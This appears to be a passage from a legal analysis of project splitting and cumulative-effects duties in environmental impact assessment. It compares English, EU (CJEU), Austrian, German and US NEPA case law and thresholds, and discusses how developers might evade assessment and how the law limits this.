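Proximity, similarity and interaction are of limited use when the works differ in kind. A road and the houses beside it are close together and affect each other, but they are not similar. English courts have dealt with many such disputes under regulations that put the Directive into domestic law. Their basic test, which is older than the Madrid ruling, asks whether a development is in reality an integral part of an inevitably more substantial one. Lawrence's *When two become one* traces the test to a 1991 case about the Swale district in Kent.

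In the High Court case *R(Wingfield) v Canterbury CC + Anr* (2019), heard by Mrs Justice Lang, a local resident argued that the council should have treated two neighbouring housing schemes at Hersden in Kent as one project. One was for up to 370 homes on the site of the former Chislet colliery, and the other was for up to 250 homes at Hoplands Farm. The colliery site lay about 30 metres from a national nature reserve.

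According to Lawrence, who is a barrister, the judge listed four relevant factors:

- common ownership, where the same person owns or promotes both sites
- simultaneous decisions, where one committee decides both applications on the same day, using reports that refer to each other
- functional interdependence, where one part cannot function without the other
- ability to stand alone, where a development has its own justification and its developer pursues it independently

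Ability to stand alone counts against a single project, while the other factors count in favour of one.

The resident's best evidence was a brochure from June 2013, in which the two sites' owners at the time jointly set out their aim of regenerating the village by developing both. They did not pursue the plan and sold the sites to different buyers, who applied separately. The council granted outline permission for Hoplands in July 2017 and for the colliery in November 2018. A planning consultant for the colliery's new owner reported that the former owners had only wanted to show that both sites could be developed. The judge concluded that there were two projects, and that nothing before the council should have prompted it to investigate the point further.

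Splitting the schemes, if that is what happened, would not have avoided an assessment, because each exceeded 150 dwellings and the council had required a full assessment of each. The Hoplands report considered the two schemes in combination. Nobody had yet applied for Hoplands when the council settled the scope of the colliery report, which at first left Hoplands out. The council then asked the developer for an update that included it. In Lawrence's account, the judge also held that the law does not require an authority to treat two developments as one after the screening stage. Once the authority has decided what the project is for screening, assessing cumulative effects is enough.

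In England, the council decides whether applications form one project, and a court will interfere only if the decision is irrational or contains some other legal error. In an infringement action, by contrast, the CJEU decides for itself whether a state should have carried out an assessment. The English approach makes outcomes hard to predict, because two councils could lawfully reach opposite answers about the same pair of applications.

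Some factors are easier to manipulate than others. A developer can put two sites into different companies, as the hydropower firms in Karnataka did, and file the applications a year apart. Lawrence advises developers to consider the risk of an assessment before they buy several nearby sites or apply for them around the same time. This is sensible advice, but a developer trying to evade assessment could use it too. Functional interdependence is harder to disguise, because wind turbines need a grid connection regardless of who owns the cable.

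### Why Burridge, Larkfleet and Ashchurch came out differently

Dependence between the parts explains most of the results in the leading English cases, including those where the other factors point elsewhere.

| Case | Developments | Use of the part without the rest | One project? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burridge (2013) | A biomass plant and a heat and power plant about 1 km away | Doubtful, since one plant supplies the other's fuel | Yes |
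| Larkfleet (2015) | A relief road and about 3,700 houses | Takes traffic out of the centre of Grantham | No |
| Wingfield (2019) | Two adjoining housing sites | Provides homes | No |
| Ashchurch (2023) | A railway bridge and future housing | None | Yes |

In Burridge, the Court of Appeal held that the council should have treated two plants as a single project, although they were different kinds of installation on separate sites. The case for this would have been weak on proximity and similarity alone, but an underground pipe would carry gas from the biomass plant to fuel the other plant. According to Estates Gazette's *Environmental impact assessment and artificial project splitting*, the question from that case is whether the developments are "part of the same substantial development".

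The road in the Grantham case was originally meant to take traffic around the town centre. A commercial developer later applied to build a large extension to the town, which the road would also serve. Larkfleet, a construction company, argued that the road and the houses were one project. The High Court disagreed, partly because the county council was building the road as highway authority while a private firm was building the houses, and partly because the two belonged to different categories of infrastructure. More importantly, Grantham needed the road with or without the extension.

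Larkfleet appealed and lost again. It relied on the Madrid ruling, but as Hawkins explains in her note on the appeal, the judges did not accept that the ban on splitting forbids separate assessment of related developments. The Directive provides for projects that affect each other by requiring an assessment of their cumulative effects. If a shared effect were enough to merge two projects, that requirement would be almost redundant. This is a good argument, and it helps to distinguish project splitting from cumulative assessment, which the CJEU conflated in the Irish case.

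It also mattered that nobody had avoided an assessment by applying separately. The road and the housing were each large enough to need one, and each assessment took account of the other development. Winning would have gained Larkfleet little beyond a single report covering both developments and perhaps a delay to a competitor's houses.

The bridge at Ashchurch is almost the opposite of the Grantham road. It was meant to open up land east of a railway line for housing. Brodies, a law firm, calls it the "bridge to nowhere" because no road would connect to it on either side once the builders had removed their temporary access roads. The planning authority and the High Court thought it could be assessed as a separate project. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the bridge could not serve any purpose until somebody built the housing, which made it hard to see as anything but the first part of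 a larger development.

The Court of Appeal warned against relying too much on earlier cases, since they only show what sort of factors may matter. That caution is reasonable, but the pattern is fairly clear. In a Llandaff case that Brodies also reports, the court held that a wastewater pumping station was not an integral part of the large housing development it would serve, because it would also serve other existing and possible developments. American courts similarly look for independent utility, meaning that a part would be worth building even if the other parts never were.

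A usefulness test also has a weakness that none of these cases exposes. A developer who cuts a project into identical pieces can nearly always show that each would be worth having alone. Half of a 40-hectare quarry is useful, and so is the first of three blocks of flats or the first ten turbines of a thirty-turbine wind farm. For pieces like these, common ownership, timing and the CJEU's emphasis on proximity and similarity are better guides, although a determined developer can arrange some of them. Wingfield does not settle how to weigh these factors against each other, because the owners, dates and justifications in that case all supported the same conclusion.

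### Later phases that are planned but uncertain

When a developer applies for the first phase while the second is still an idea, English courts generally don't require the authority to assess what it can't know. In the Substation Action case, objectors challenged the government's consent for two offshore wind farms because the assessment left out a future substation extension. Brodies reports that the extension was at too early a stage to provide reliable information. The court held that the Secretary of State was entitled to find that this uncertainty prevented a reliable cumulative assessment, and to grant consent anyway. In litigation over the Sizewell C nuclear power station, the assessment did not have to include the plant's permanent supply of drinking water.

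The High Court took the same approach on 6 March 2026, in a case about a new slip road off the A2 at Canterbury. The road was about 950 metres long, well below the 2 km at which national guidance suggests an assessment is more likely to be necessary, and the council had decided at screening that no assessment was needed. Everyone accepted that the road would inevitably take up spaces at a park-and-ride site. A local resident argued that the car park would then have to expand, perhaps into a multi-storey building or onto neighbouring water meadows, and that the council should have assessed this too.

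According to the Solicitors Journal's *Swire v Canterbury City Council*, the judge, Karen Walden-Smith, rejected the claim. An authority has to consider cumulative effects only where a realistic assessment is possible, and nobody had drawn up a scheme for the car park. Any assessment would have been guesswork because several sites and designs were still open. She found no salami slicing, because the road and the expansion had never been treated as one project. The council's planning policy set aside land for an expansion, and the developer of a nearby housing estate was to contribute £1.1 million, but neither amounted to a scheme that anyone could assess.

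The reasoning on cumulative effects is persuasive, but the point about salami slicing is less so, at least as the journal reports it. Developers who split a project also avoid treating the parts as one, so the lack of a common label is weak evidence that the parts are separate projects. A better reason for the same result is that the slip road had its own purpose. Under the local plan, the road was meant to support the regeneration of an industrial estate and reduce congestion on the inner ring road, and it would do both whether or not anyone enlarged the car park.

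This also helps to reconcile the Canterbury ruling with Ashchurch, where the bridge was part of a larger project even though the housing was still in the future. An authority seems to be allowed to leave uncertain later phases out of its assessment when the first phase makes sense without them. If the first phase has no other purpose, the authority can't treat it as complete in itself just because details of the rest are missing, and presumably has to assess the larger development as well as the available information allows. The English courts have not stated the distinction in quite these terms, and a case in between could go either way, such as a road that would be modestly useful alone but three times wider than current traffic requires.

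The approach gives developers a reason to keep later phases vague, because an authority can assess a second phase from detailed drawings but not from a mention of "potential for expansion". An authority can limit this by checking the first application for signs of a later phase, such as oversized pipes, a junction with an arm that leads into a field, or a grid connection with far more capacity than the first phase needs. These features are expensive, so a developer is unlikely to include them without expecting to use them.

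## When must a small project be judged together with its neighbours and its own earlier stages?

A developer who keeps a second phase vague can often stop the authority from assessing it with the first. But the second phase will eventually need its own permit. When the authority screens it, EU law requires the authority to consider its combined effects with the first phase, which by then exists, even if the two are separate projects. The same duty applies to neighbouring works by unrelated developers.

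### The wording of the duty

An authority that screens a project applies the criteria in Annex III of the Directive, one of which is cumulation. Before 2014, the authority had to consider "the cumulation with other projects", but the criterion now covers only existing and approved projects. Authorities no longer have to guess at plans that nobody has approved, but the criterion also leaves out projects whose applications are pending.

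The Annex III criteria apply to legislators as well as to officials. Under the CJEU's *Arrêt de la Cour (deuxième chambre)* (2023), better known as *WertInvest*, a member state that sets its own thresholds for Annex II projects must consider the projects' size, their cumulation with other projects, their location and the character of their effects. A state that considers size alone exceeds its discretion. The Court added that a state may not exclude any of the criteria, explicitly or by implication. An authority that screens a single project must check it against all of them and then apply those that are relevant.

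So an authority must consider cumulation, though it may conclude that it doesn't matter for a particular project. Members of the public who meet their country's conditions for bringing a case can challenge both the substance and the procedure of a decision that no assessment is necessary.

### An airport terminal and the expansion that followed

The Salzburg Airport case illustrates how the duty applies to a developer's own earlier stages. In July 2002 the airport company applied to build another terminal, saying that new rules on checking hold luggage had left its existing facilities unable to handle peak passenger numbers. It got the permit in April 2003 and built the terminal over the following year. In 2004 it applied to expand the airport onto about 90,000 m² to the south-west, for warehouses, car parks and aircraft stands, and almost 120,000 m² to the north-west, mainly for hangars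 and general aviation. It also wanted to alter the taxiways, but not the runway.

Under Austrian law, a change to an airport needed examination only if it would probably add 20,000 or more aircraft movements a year. Neither the terminal nor the expansion met that threshold, but in 2006 the province's environment office asked for an assessment of both together. The provincial government refused, but Austria's environment tribunal ordered the assessment, and the airport company appealed.

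In *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 21 March 2013*, usually called *Salzburger Flughafen*, the CJEU rejected the threshold for two reasons. The threshold was so high that, in practice, changes to small and medium-sized airports would never be assessed. It also considered only quantity and ignored location, although Annex III requires states to pay particular attention to densely populated areas and the airport is close to the city.

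A threshold measured in flights also works poorly for airport buildings. A terminal, a hangar and a car park each make it easier to run a busier airport, but a developer can argue that none of them adds many flights by itself.

The CJEU was more cautious about the two stages. It said that taking account of cumulative effects "can be necessary" to stop developers from defeating the Directive by splitting projects. The Austrian court had already concluded that the expansion had to be judged with the terminal, because the two were objectively linked and followed each other in time. The CJEU told it to decide whether, and how far, their effects had to be assessed as a whole. So an earlier stage doesn't automatically become part of the later project, but an authority can't ignore it just because that stage already has a permit and is in use.

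### Which neighbours count

An authority needs to know which other projects to consider and how far away to look for them. Both questions arose in the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 11 February 2015* (2015), known as *Marktgemeinde Straßwalchen* after the Austrian municipality that brought it with 59 other applicants.

In 2011 the Austrian economy minister allowed an oil and gas company to drill an exploratory well, up to 4,150 metres deep, without an environmental assessment. If the company found gas, it could extract up to one million cubic metres in total as a trial, at 150,000 to 250,000 a day. That rate was below the threshold in Annex I, which makes an assessment mandatory when commercial extraction exceeds 500,000 cubic metres of gas a day. The minister had not considered the roughly 30 gas wells already in the same municipality.

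The Court first held that the Annex I entry didn't apply, because its daily limits are meant for extraction that lasts some time, whereas a trial only tests whether a deposit is worth exploiting. But the well was a deep drilling under Annex II, so the authority had to screen it, and in doing so ask whether the effects of other projects might make the well's own effects worse.

The Austrian court had asked whether only projects of the same kind counted, specifically other drilling sites in the municipality. The CJEU held that, where no such limits are specified, the duty also covers projects of other kinds and projects outside the municipality. Authorities therefore have to look as far as the effects reach. Projects as different as a gas well and a quarry can put lorries on the same village street or draw on the same groundwater.

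Austria's Supreme Administrative Court still applies the rule that the assessment cannot depend on municipal boundaries, citing its own ruling in the Straßwalchen case (gesetzefinden.at, 2025).

*Straßwalchen* settles a lot about cumulative assessment, but not whether the gas drawn from wells in the same field must be added together. Austria applied the daily limit on gas to each well separately, so an operator could have drawn 250,000 cubic metres a day from each of three wells, 750,000 in all, without exceeding it. The Austrian court asked whether the Directive allowed this. The CJEU didn't answer because it had found that the limit did not apply to exploratory drilling.

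### What an authority has to show

Kaliakra, on Bulgaria's Black Sea coast, is an important site for birds, with 310 species, about 100 of which need special measures to conserve their habitats. Wind farms can disturb the birds. In 2007 Bulgaria decided that four wind projects there did not need an assessment. The European Commission complained that the four decisions had essentially the same wording and no real reasoning. Bulgaria replied that it had expressly stated in the decisions that it expected no cumulative effects.

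In the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 14 January 2016* (2016), the Court held that a bare statement that there will be no cumulative effects does not prove that anybody examined them in detail. Bulgaria had produced no other evidence of such an examination. The Commission didn't have to show that the four projects together would have harmed the birds. In practice, this is probably the most useful of the four judgments for objectors, because it is much easier to prove that an analysis is missing than that the number of geese will fall.

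Three of the four wind farms were never built, and their screening decisions lapsed after five years, but Bulgaria had still broken the screening rules in all four cases. For the wind farm that went ahead, it had also broken the more basic duty to assess projects with significant effects before permitting them.

The Court decided the Salzburg, Straßwalchen and Kaliakra cases under the older wording of Annex III. It would probably decide the first two the same way today, since the terminal and the gas wells already existed. The outcome in Kaliakra is less certain, because three of the wind farms had cleared screening but never received a building permit. A state could now argue that they were neither existing nor approved, though that argument would be weaker for the wind farms in the area that did have permits.

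### Thresholds so high that there is nothing to screen

The duty to consider neighbours has little effect if a project never reaches screening, which was the problem in *WertInvest*. A hotel company wanted to replace the InterContinental hotel in Vienna with a complex of hotel, conference, office and residential space, with an underground ice rink and a car park. The plot lies at the centre of a UNESCO World Heritage Site. Under Austrian law, an urban development needed an assessment only if it covered at least 15 hectares and had more than 150,000 m² of floor space. The project would have covered 1.55 hectares, with 89,000 m² of floor space.

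The complex was at 10% of the 15-hectare threshold and 59% of the floor-space threshold, and it had to reach both. A developer could build nine such complexes side by side without reaching 15 hectares, although their combined floor space would be more than five times the floor-space threshold.

The Court held that the Directive does not allow these thresholds. Austria had set lower thresholds for shopping centres and car parks in protected areas, but it applied the same two thresholds to urban development everywhere. The Court also said that in a city, where space is limited, thresholds this high exempt most projects in advance. It left the Vienna court to determine whether they exempted all or almost all of them. The Austrian government had conceded at the hearing that the thresholds might be too high and said it was changing the law.

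According to the CJEU's press release *The requirement to carry out an environmental impact assessment* (2023), the judgment also means that an authority may not grant building permits for individual works within a larger urban development until it has finished screening the development and, if necessary, assessing it. Otherwise the first few buildings could go up before anybody had considered the development as a whole.

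### How Austria turned the duty into arithmetic

An instruction to "consider the combined effects" is hard to apply consistently and gives a developer little idea of what to expect, so Austria's EIA Act contains a calculation. The CJEU quoted the rules below in *WertInvest*, from the version of the Act that applied to the Vienna hotel. Austria amended the Act in 2023.

The calculation applies to a project of a listed kind that is below the threshold. The authority works through it in four steps:

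1. It identifies other projects that are similar and have a spatial link to the new one. They must exist, have a permit, or have been the subject of an earlier application.
2. It checks whether the new project has at least 25% of the capacity in the threshold. If not, it stops there. This is the minimum share.
3. It adds the capacities together and compares the total with the threshold.
4. If the total reaches the threshold, it examines whether the combined effects are likely to be significantly harmful, and requires an assessment of the new project if they are.

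The authority carries out the examination when the new project is at least 25% of the threshold size and, together with similar neighbouring projects, meets or exceeds the threshold.

Austria adds neighbouring works together, as aggregation does, but doesn't treat them as a single project. If the total reaches the threshold, this leads only to a closer look, not to a mandatory assessment. Neighbouring works count no matter who owns them, whereas the Irish forestry rule counted only the same applicant's planting.

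Austria goes further than the current wording of Annex III in one respect, since it counts an earlier application that is still pending if that application is complete. This closes most of the gap for two projects filed in quick succession, but it doesn't clearly cover two applications filed on the same day, because neither is earlier.

It also falls short because the authority adds up only similar projects, although the Court held in *Straßwalchen* that the duty is not generally limited to projects of the same kind. The limit has a practical reason, since capacities in different units, such as 2,000 pigs and 15 hectares of gravel, can't be added together. But neighbouring projects of different kinds can pollute the same river, and an authority that relies on the calculation alone will overlook their combined effect.

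### Thirty units beside an existing eighty

Suppose the threshold is 100 units, which could be hectares or hundreds of animals. A developer applies for 30 units next to similar projects with a combined capacity of 80. The new project exceeds the minimum share of 25, and the total of 110 exceeds the threshold, so the authority must examine the combined effects. Small changes to the figures lead to different results:

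| New project | Neighbouring projects | Total that counts | Does the authority examine the combined effects? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 80, similar | 110 | Yes |
| 30 | 60, similar | 90 | No, because the total is below 100 |
| 24 | 80, similar | 104 | No, because the new project is below 25 |
| 24 | 300, similar | 324 | No, for the same reason |
| 30 | 80, of another kind | 30 | No, because dissimilar projects don't count |

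The fourth row shows the main weakness of a minimum share. The minimum stays the same however crowded the area already is, so a project of 24 units avoids examination even where its neighbours already total three times the threshold. Any number of developers could add 24 units each. The minimum share also gives a developer who wants 30 units a new reason to split the project, since two applications for 15 would each fall below the minimum of 25. The authority could then apply the single-project test and treat them as one application for 30, but only if it noticed the split.

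The minimum share applies only to the new project. If the existing 80 units belong to eight farms with 10 units each, the authority never examined any of them under this calculation, but it counts all 80 units against a developer who wants to add 30.

A minimum share spares officials a lot of trivial work. Without one, every garden shed beside a large estate would need an examination. A lower minimum, such as 10%, would cover the project of 24 units and still leave out the sheds. It would also require more screening, which the national authorities surveyed for the European Commission said costs roughly €4,000 to €7,000 each time. That seems high for a shed but modest for a project a quarter of the size that always needs an assessment.

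This problem arose with the Vienna hotel in 2018, when the provincial government cited the minimum share as its reason for not considering the hotel together with other projects. It presumably meant the hotel's land area, which at 1.55 hectares was about 10% of the threshold, since the floor space was well above 25% of its own threshold. Where a law has two thresholds and a project must reach both, requiring a minimum share of each makes it even easier to avoid examination, especially for a tall building on a small plot.

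### Small extensions over seven years

For urban development in Austria, the authority counts only the capacity it approved in the last five years, plus the capacity or extension the developer is now applying for. Under a footnote in the Act, a completed urban development, or a completed part of one, no longer counts as urban development. Extensions to most other kinds of project come under a separate section of the Act with its own tests.

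Suppose a developer builds on one site in stages over seven years, and the threshold is again 100. This table applies the five-year look-back and the 25% minimum share to three schedules, leaving aside the footnote on completed works:

| Stages | Total after seven years | When the five-year sum reaches 100 | Is that application at least 25? | Examined? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 in each of years 1, 3, 4 and 5 | 120 | Year 5 | Yes | Yes |
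| 30 in each of years 1, 3, 5 and 7 | 120 | Never | – | No |
| 20 every year | 140 | Year 5 | No | No |

The first two developers build the same amount, but the second stays under the threshold by waiting. When it applies in year 7, the stage from year 1 no longer counts and the other three add up to 90. A developer can continue like this indefinitely, adding just under 100 units every five years, or nearly 400 in two decades. A look-back of seven or ten years would include all four stages, which total 120.

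The third developer builds the most and avoids examination for a different reason. Its five-year sum reaches 100 in year 5, but no single application reaches the minimum share of 25. A longer look-back period would make no difference, and the developer could even apply for 24 units every month without being examined. One solution is to apply the minimum share to the developer's combined stages over the whole look-back period instead of to the latest application. The third developer would then pass 25 in its second year, with 40 units, and the authority would examine the application in year 5.

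A very long look-back has drawbacks too. Sites change hands, old permits may record capacity in different units, and the developer in year 20 may have no connection with the developer in year 1. There is also a reasonable argument for disregarding permits that nobody used. But a fixed period treats an unused permit and a finished building alike, even though the building still casts a shadow and attracts traffic after six years.

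Advocate General Collins drew this distinction in his opinion to the Court in *WertInvest*, announced in the CJEU's *Advocate General Collins* (2022). He thought a state could leave out projects that had not been started and had become unlikely to go ahead after a period such as five years, provided no administrative or court proceedings about them were pending. But he considered the Austrian rule as a whole incompatible with the Directive, because it counted only similar urban developments, left out existing ones and applied only to projects that reached at least 25% of the threshold.

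The Court did not rule on any of this. It had already rejected the thresholds of 15 hectares and 150,000 m², so the Vienna authorities had to screen the hotel directly against Annex III and did not need the calculation. It is therefore uncertain whether a 25% minimum share or a five-year look-back is lawful.

The minimum share can reasonably be defended, because the Directive lets states set thresholds below which projects need no screening, and 25% of a larger threshold is another such threshold. But a state may not implicitly exclude any of the Annex III criteria, and the Austrian calculation excludes cumulation completely for a project of 24 units beside neighbours totalling 300. This objection seems the stronger argument where the neighbourhood is already crowded. A minimum share that fell as the neighbours' total rose would probably be safer than a flat one.

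The look-back for finished works is harder to defend. Annex III refers to existing projects without any limit on their age.

### Germany's narrower definition

Germany also adds projects together, but it is stricter about which ones count. Since a 2017 reform, its EIA Act has treated projects as cumulating if they are of the same kind and closely connected, whether they have one developer or several. To be closely connected, projects must affect overlapping areas and be functionally and economically related to each other. Technical installations must also share operational or structural facilities.

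The definition contains no minimum percentage and no number of years. If developers apply together for cumulating projects whose combined size reaches the threshold for a mandatory assessment, each project needs one, without further examination of whether the effects are significant.

If the 30 units and the 80 units belong to neighbours with no connection to each other, German law doesn't add them together, because the projects have no functional or economic relationship. In Austria, the spatial link would be enough to add them together. But if two related companies plan the 30 and the 80 together around a shared access road and workshop, the German total of 110 makes an assessment mandatory, while the Austrian calculation leads only to an examination.

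The German rule is thus closer to the single-project test, and both depend largely on functional interdependence. The German rule would suit a case like the Karnataka dam, where two subsidiaries shared a powerhouse building. It is less useful against an unconnected series of small quarries that together ruin a valley. For those, a German authority must rely on the general duty to consider cumulation when it screens each quarry, and that duty does not apply if the quarry is too small to need screening.

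The choice between the two approaches depends on whether a legislator would rather group too many projects together or too few. Austria's spatial link covers unrelated developers as well as those who split projects to avoid assessment, so it needs a second step in which the authority can exempt harmless combinations. Germany does not need that step because its definition already excludes most projects that are neighbours only by chance.

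### The late developer's burden

Counting neighbouring projects can seem unfair to the last developer to apply. The developer with 30 units may have to pay for an assessment, and wait many months for it, because others have already built 80, perhaps without paying for one themselves. If that developer had applied first, it would have avoided the assessment. The rule also gives developers a reason to rush, since whoever files a complete application first, even by a week, does not have the rival's units counted against them.

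The objection has little force when the same developer built the earlier stage, as at Salzburg. The airport company had benefited from building its terminal without an assessment, so it could hardly complain when the terminal was later counted. It still argued, with the Austrian government's support, that legal certainty prevented the authorities from applying the Directive directly against it when Austrian law required no assessment. The CJEU rejected this and held that the airport, as the user of the land, had to bear the consequences of a decision that an assessment was necessary.

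The best argument for judging an unrelated developer's project together with its neighbours is that environmental harm often isn't proportional to the amount of development. A river may dilute the waste from 80 units but not from 110, so the last 30 do more damage than the first 30. The authority can also still refuse or change the last project, whereas the earlier ones already have permits. If the authority exempts each project because it is small, nobody examines the total harm. The Court gave much the same reason in *Straßwalchen* for the duty to consider projects together.

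The reply justifies examining the late project, but it doesn't show that the late developer should pay for the whole examination. A developer knows its own plans but not its neighbours' emissions, which may be confidential. An authority could reduce the unfairness by collecting the background data itself and sharing it with every applicant in the area. A strategic assessment of the whole area would spread the cost further and come early enough to influence the first projects as well as the last. Austria makes a small concession by using a simplified procedure for assessments that result from cumulation. The minimum share is a larger concession, which protects the small late developer but lets small projects accumulate.

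### Would faster assessments change screening?

The regulation that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would limit full assessment of extensions to major ones that are at least as risky as the original project. This would make cumulation at screening more important. If an operator started with 80 units and added 20 at a time, no single extension would meet that test. Whether the authority ever required an assessment would depend on whether it compared the original project with the latest extension alone or with all the extensions together.

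The Commission's proposal would also require authorities to finish screening in 45 days, half the time they have now. That is probably enough for a simple project on an empty site. Assessing cumulative effects takes longer, because the authority needs information about other people's projects, including some across a municipal or national border. A shorter limit would make authorities more tempted to write, as Bulgaria did four times at Kaliakra, that no cumulative effects are expected. An authority with an up-to-date map of existing and approved projects could meet the deadline more easily, and would have some evidence if anyone challenged its decision.

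## How do American courts decide whether a project has been segmented?

Lawsuits over segmentation usually target an agency, not a developer, because the agency decides how much of a larger plan one environmental document will cover. NEPA gives objectors no right to sue, so they rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, as Hood explains in *The Same NEPA Proposal or Connected NEPA Actions* (2010). That act lets a court set aside an agency decision that is arbitrary or capricious. A judge who thinks the agency drew the boundaries in the wrong place may still uphold them if the agency had a rational explanation.

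### Connected, cumulative and similar actions

For decades, the main rule on project boundaries was a 1978 Council on Environmental Quality regulation. It required agencies to consider connected, cumulative and similar actions when they set the scope of an impact statement. The Council's *Update to the Regulations Implementing the Procedural Provisions* (2020) was the first comprehensive revision in more than forty years. The Council's *Terminology and Index* (2010) contains the earlier text.

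Actions are connected if they meet any of these descriptions:

- they automatically trigger other actions that may require impact statements
- they cannot or will not go ahead unless other actions happen earlier or at the same time
- they are interdependent parts of a larger action and depend on it for their justification

Courts rarely find an automatic trigger, according to Hood, because the agency must have no choice about the later action. In one case an agency had made rules for issuing permits to build power lines. The rules did not automatically trigger the permits, since the agency could still reject every application. Most disputes are therefore about whether one part needs another. Hood describes several:

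| Parts | Connected? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A forest road and the timber sales it would serve | Yes | Neither would happen without the other |
| The testing and construction stages of a 500 MW geothermal plant | Yes | Each stage prepared for the next, and only the plant justified them |
| A radio antenna and its access road | No | The antenna had stood for two years without the road |
| A gas pipeline and proposed new wells | No | The pipeline could serve existing wells |
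| Two highway projects and better public transport in Utah | No | Each would relieve some congestion alone |

The gas pipeline had far more capacity than the existing wells needed, but this court considered it enough that the pipeline had some present use.

Cumulative actions are proposed actions whose combined effects would be significant, even if the actions don't depend on each other. A court applied this definition to several proposals for off-road vehicle trails that fed into one regional network, because each trail added to the effects of the others. The regulation also defined a broader term, "cumulative impact". An agency reviewing one action had to add that action's effects to those of past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever carried them out. So two mines proposed at once might need a joint statement as cumulative actions, whereas a mine that opened ten years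 ago would only appear in a new mine's statement as part of the background.

Similar actions share something, such as timing or geography, that makes it sensible to compare them. Agencies had the most discretion over this category, because under the regulation an agency "may wish" to cover such actions in one statement and should do so only when that was the best way to assess them. In one Ninth Circuit case, the timber sales were next to each other in the same watershed, used the same harvesting methods and were managed by the same staff, but the court let the agency review them separately. Proximity and similarity are two of the three features that the CJEU told the Madrid court to consider, so a European court might well have treated those sales as one project. American courts give much more weight to whether the parts depend on each other.

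A separate provision covered whether an action was significant enough to need a full statement. An agency could not avoid a finding of significance by calling an action temporary or "breaking it down into small component parts". The provision did not mention intent. It also gave no test for identifying a component part, so courts had to return to the definition of connected actions or use their own tests.

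### Plans that nobody has formally proposed

The Supreme Court set the most important limit on combined review in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). *Thomas v. Peterson* (Hapke 1985), an article by a lawyer at the US Department of Agriculture, describes the dispute. The Interior Department was preparing one impact statement on its national coal-leasing programme and others on individual developments. The Sierra Club wanted another on coal development across the Northern Great Plains. The department replied that it had no plan for that region.

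The appeals court sided with the Sierra Club after weighing four factors: how likely the programme was to happen, whether useful information about its effects was available, how far the government was already committing resources, and how severe the effects might be. The Supreme Court reversed because the Act requires a statement on a "proposal", and the government had made local and national proposals but had at most contemplated a regional programme. A court could not use the four factors to demand a statement before a proposal existed.

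The Supreme Court said that when several coal proposals with cumulative effects on a region are before an agency at the same time, the agency must consider their consequences together. Unlike Annex III in Europe, this duty covers pending applications. But the Sierra Club had not shown that the department acted arbitrarily in deciding that the proposals in this region did not need a joint statement.

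When a rule applies only to proposals, agencies have a reason to avoid making them. Hapke complained that courts which distinguished proposed actions from contemplated ones encouraged agencies to keep their planning informal or define each proposal narrowly. The Council on Environmental Quality's 1978 regulation reduced this problem by providing that a proposal exists once an agency has a goal, is actively preparing to choose between ways of achieving it, and can meaningfully evaluate the effects. An agency could therefore have a proposal "in fact" without announcing one. In the geothermal case, the court considered whether there was really a single plan to build a power plant, even though each stage had separate paperwork.

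### Independent utility and the highway tests

Courts developed the independent-utility test for highways, where the problem of scope is unavoidable because every road connects to another and states plan their networks decades ahead. In the early 1970s, Iowa had a 20-year plan for nearly 2,000 miles of highway and applied for federal money for seven of those miles. Opponents wanted an impact statement on the whole plan. A trial court considered a statement covering 14 miles sufficient.

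The Environmental Law Reporter's *Indian Lookout Alliance v. Volpe* (1973) summarises an appeals court ruling on a 14-mile segment of a highway plan. The court recognised that reviewing a short segment would hide the plan's cumulative effects and rule out alternatives, but that a statement on 2,000 miles of tentative highway would be expensive and contain little useful information. It decided that a statement should cover a segment with independent utility. The 14 miles did not qualify, and the court did not consider the county line at one end an appropriate place to stop. It sent the case back so that the statement could cover a planned 36-mile link between two major highways.

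The Federal Highway Administration later adopted three requirements for the stretch of road in a single environmental document:

- it must connect logical end points (in the jargon, "logical termini") and be long enough for a broad look at the environment
- it must be usable, and a reasonable way to spend the money, even if nobody makes any other transport improvements in the area
- it must not restrict the alternatives for other foreseeable transport improvements

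The requirement of logical end points stops a state from ending its review at the edge of a wetland. The requirement of independent utility stops it from building a road that is only useful if it later builds another. The requirement about alternatives covers a road that is useful by itself but leads straight to a nature reserve, so any extension would have to go through it.

A road can meet some of these requirements more clearly than others. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Swain v. Brinegar* describes an earlier federal rule that required a section to be as long as practicable and to end at places such as major crossroads or population centres. The court found that the state had wrongly confined its environmental impact statement to one segment. By contrast, opponents lost a case about a connector road at Jamestown, Rhode Island, between the bridges on either side of an island. The bridges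 were logical end points because they were the only way for cars to get on or off the island, even though they did not generate traffic. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Conservation Law Found. v. Federal Highway Admin.* says the court also accepted that it mattered more whether the project had independent utility and whether it left alternatives open.

That ranking seems right. Ending at a major crossroads is some evidence that a road is useful without an extension, but a state can find a crossroads near almost any place it wants its review to end.

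### A logging road and a short subway

The clearest example of a part with no use of its own comes from *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), a case in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Forest Service wanted to build a gravel road into the Jersey Jack area of a national forest in Idaho to sell the timber there. The area borders the Salmon River and lies in a corridor that wildlife officials had identified for the recovery of the endangered Rocky Mountain gray wolf.

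In February 1981 the Forest Service assessed the road alone and found that it would have no significant impact. It approved one timber sale nine months later and another in June 1982, each after a separate assessment that also found no significant impact. Nobody had assessed the road and the sales together, although wildlife and environmental agencies warned that sediment from them could harm the river's salmon and steelhead trout.

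The court held that the road and the sales were connected actions because the loggers needed the road to reach the timber, and the Forest Service would not have built it without the timber. In its own assessment, the Service gave access to timber as the reason for the road and rejected the option of building nothing because it would not provide that access. The Service also counted the timber as the road's benefit in its cost-benefit analysis. It mentioned other benefits but did not claim that they alone would justify the road.

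The judgment also defines a segment as having independent utility if "the agency might reasonably consider constructing only the segment in question". Slight usefulness is therefore not enough. For example, hikers might enjoy a logging road, but no sensible agency would build one at that price just for them.

The Forest Service also made an argument that comes up whenever somebody builds in stages. It said that it would consider the combined effects later, when it assessed each sale. The court replied that this would be too late, because the road's route and even the need for it depended on where the loggers would cut. Once the road existed, only timber sales could recover most of its cost, which "swings the balance decidedly in favor of timber sales". This is a good objection to any system that relies on assessing cumulative effects at the last stage, because even if the authority then measures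 the total harm accurately, it has lost the easiest way to avoid it.

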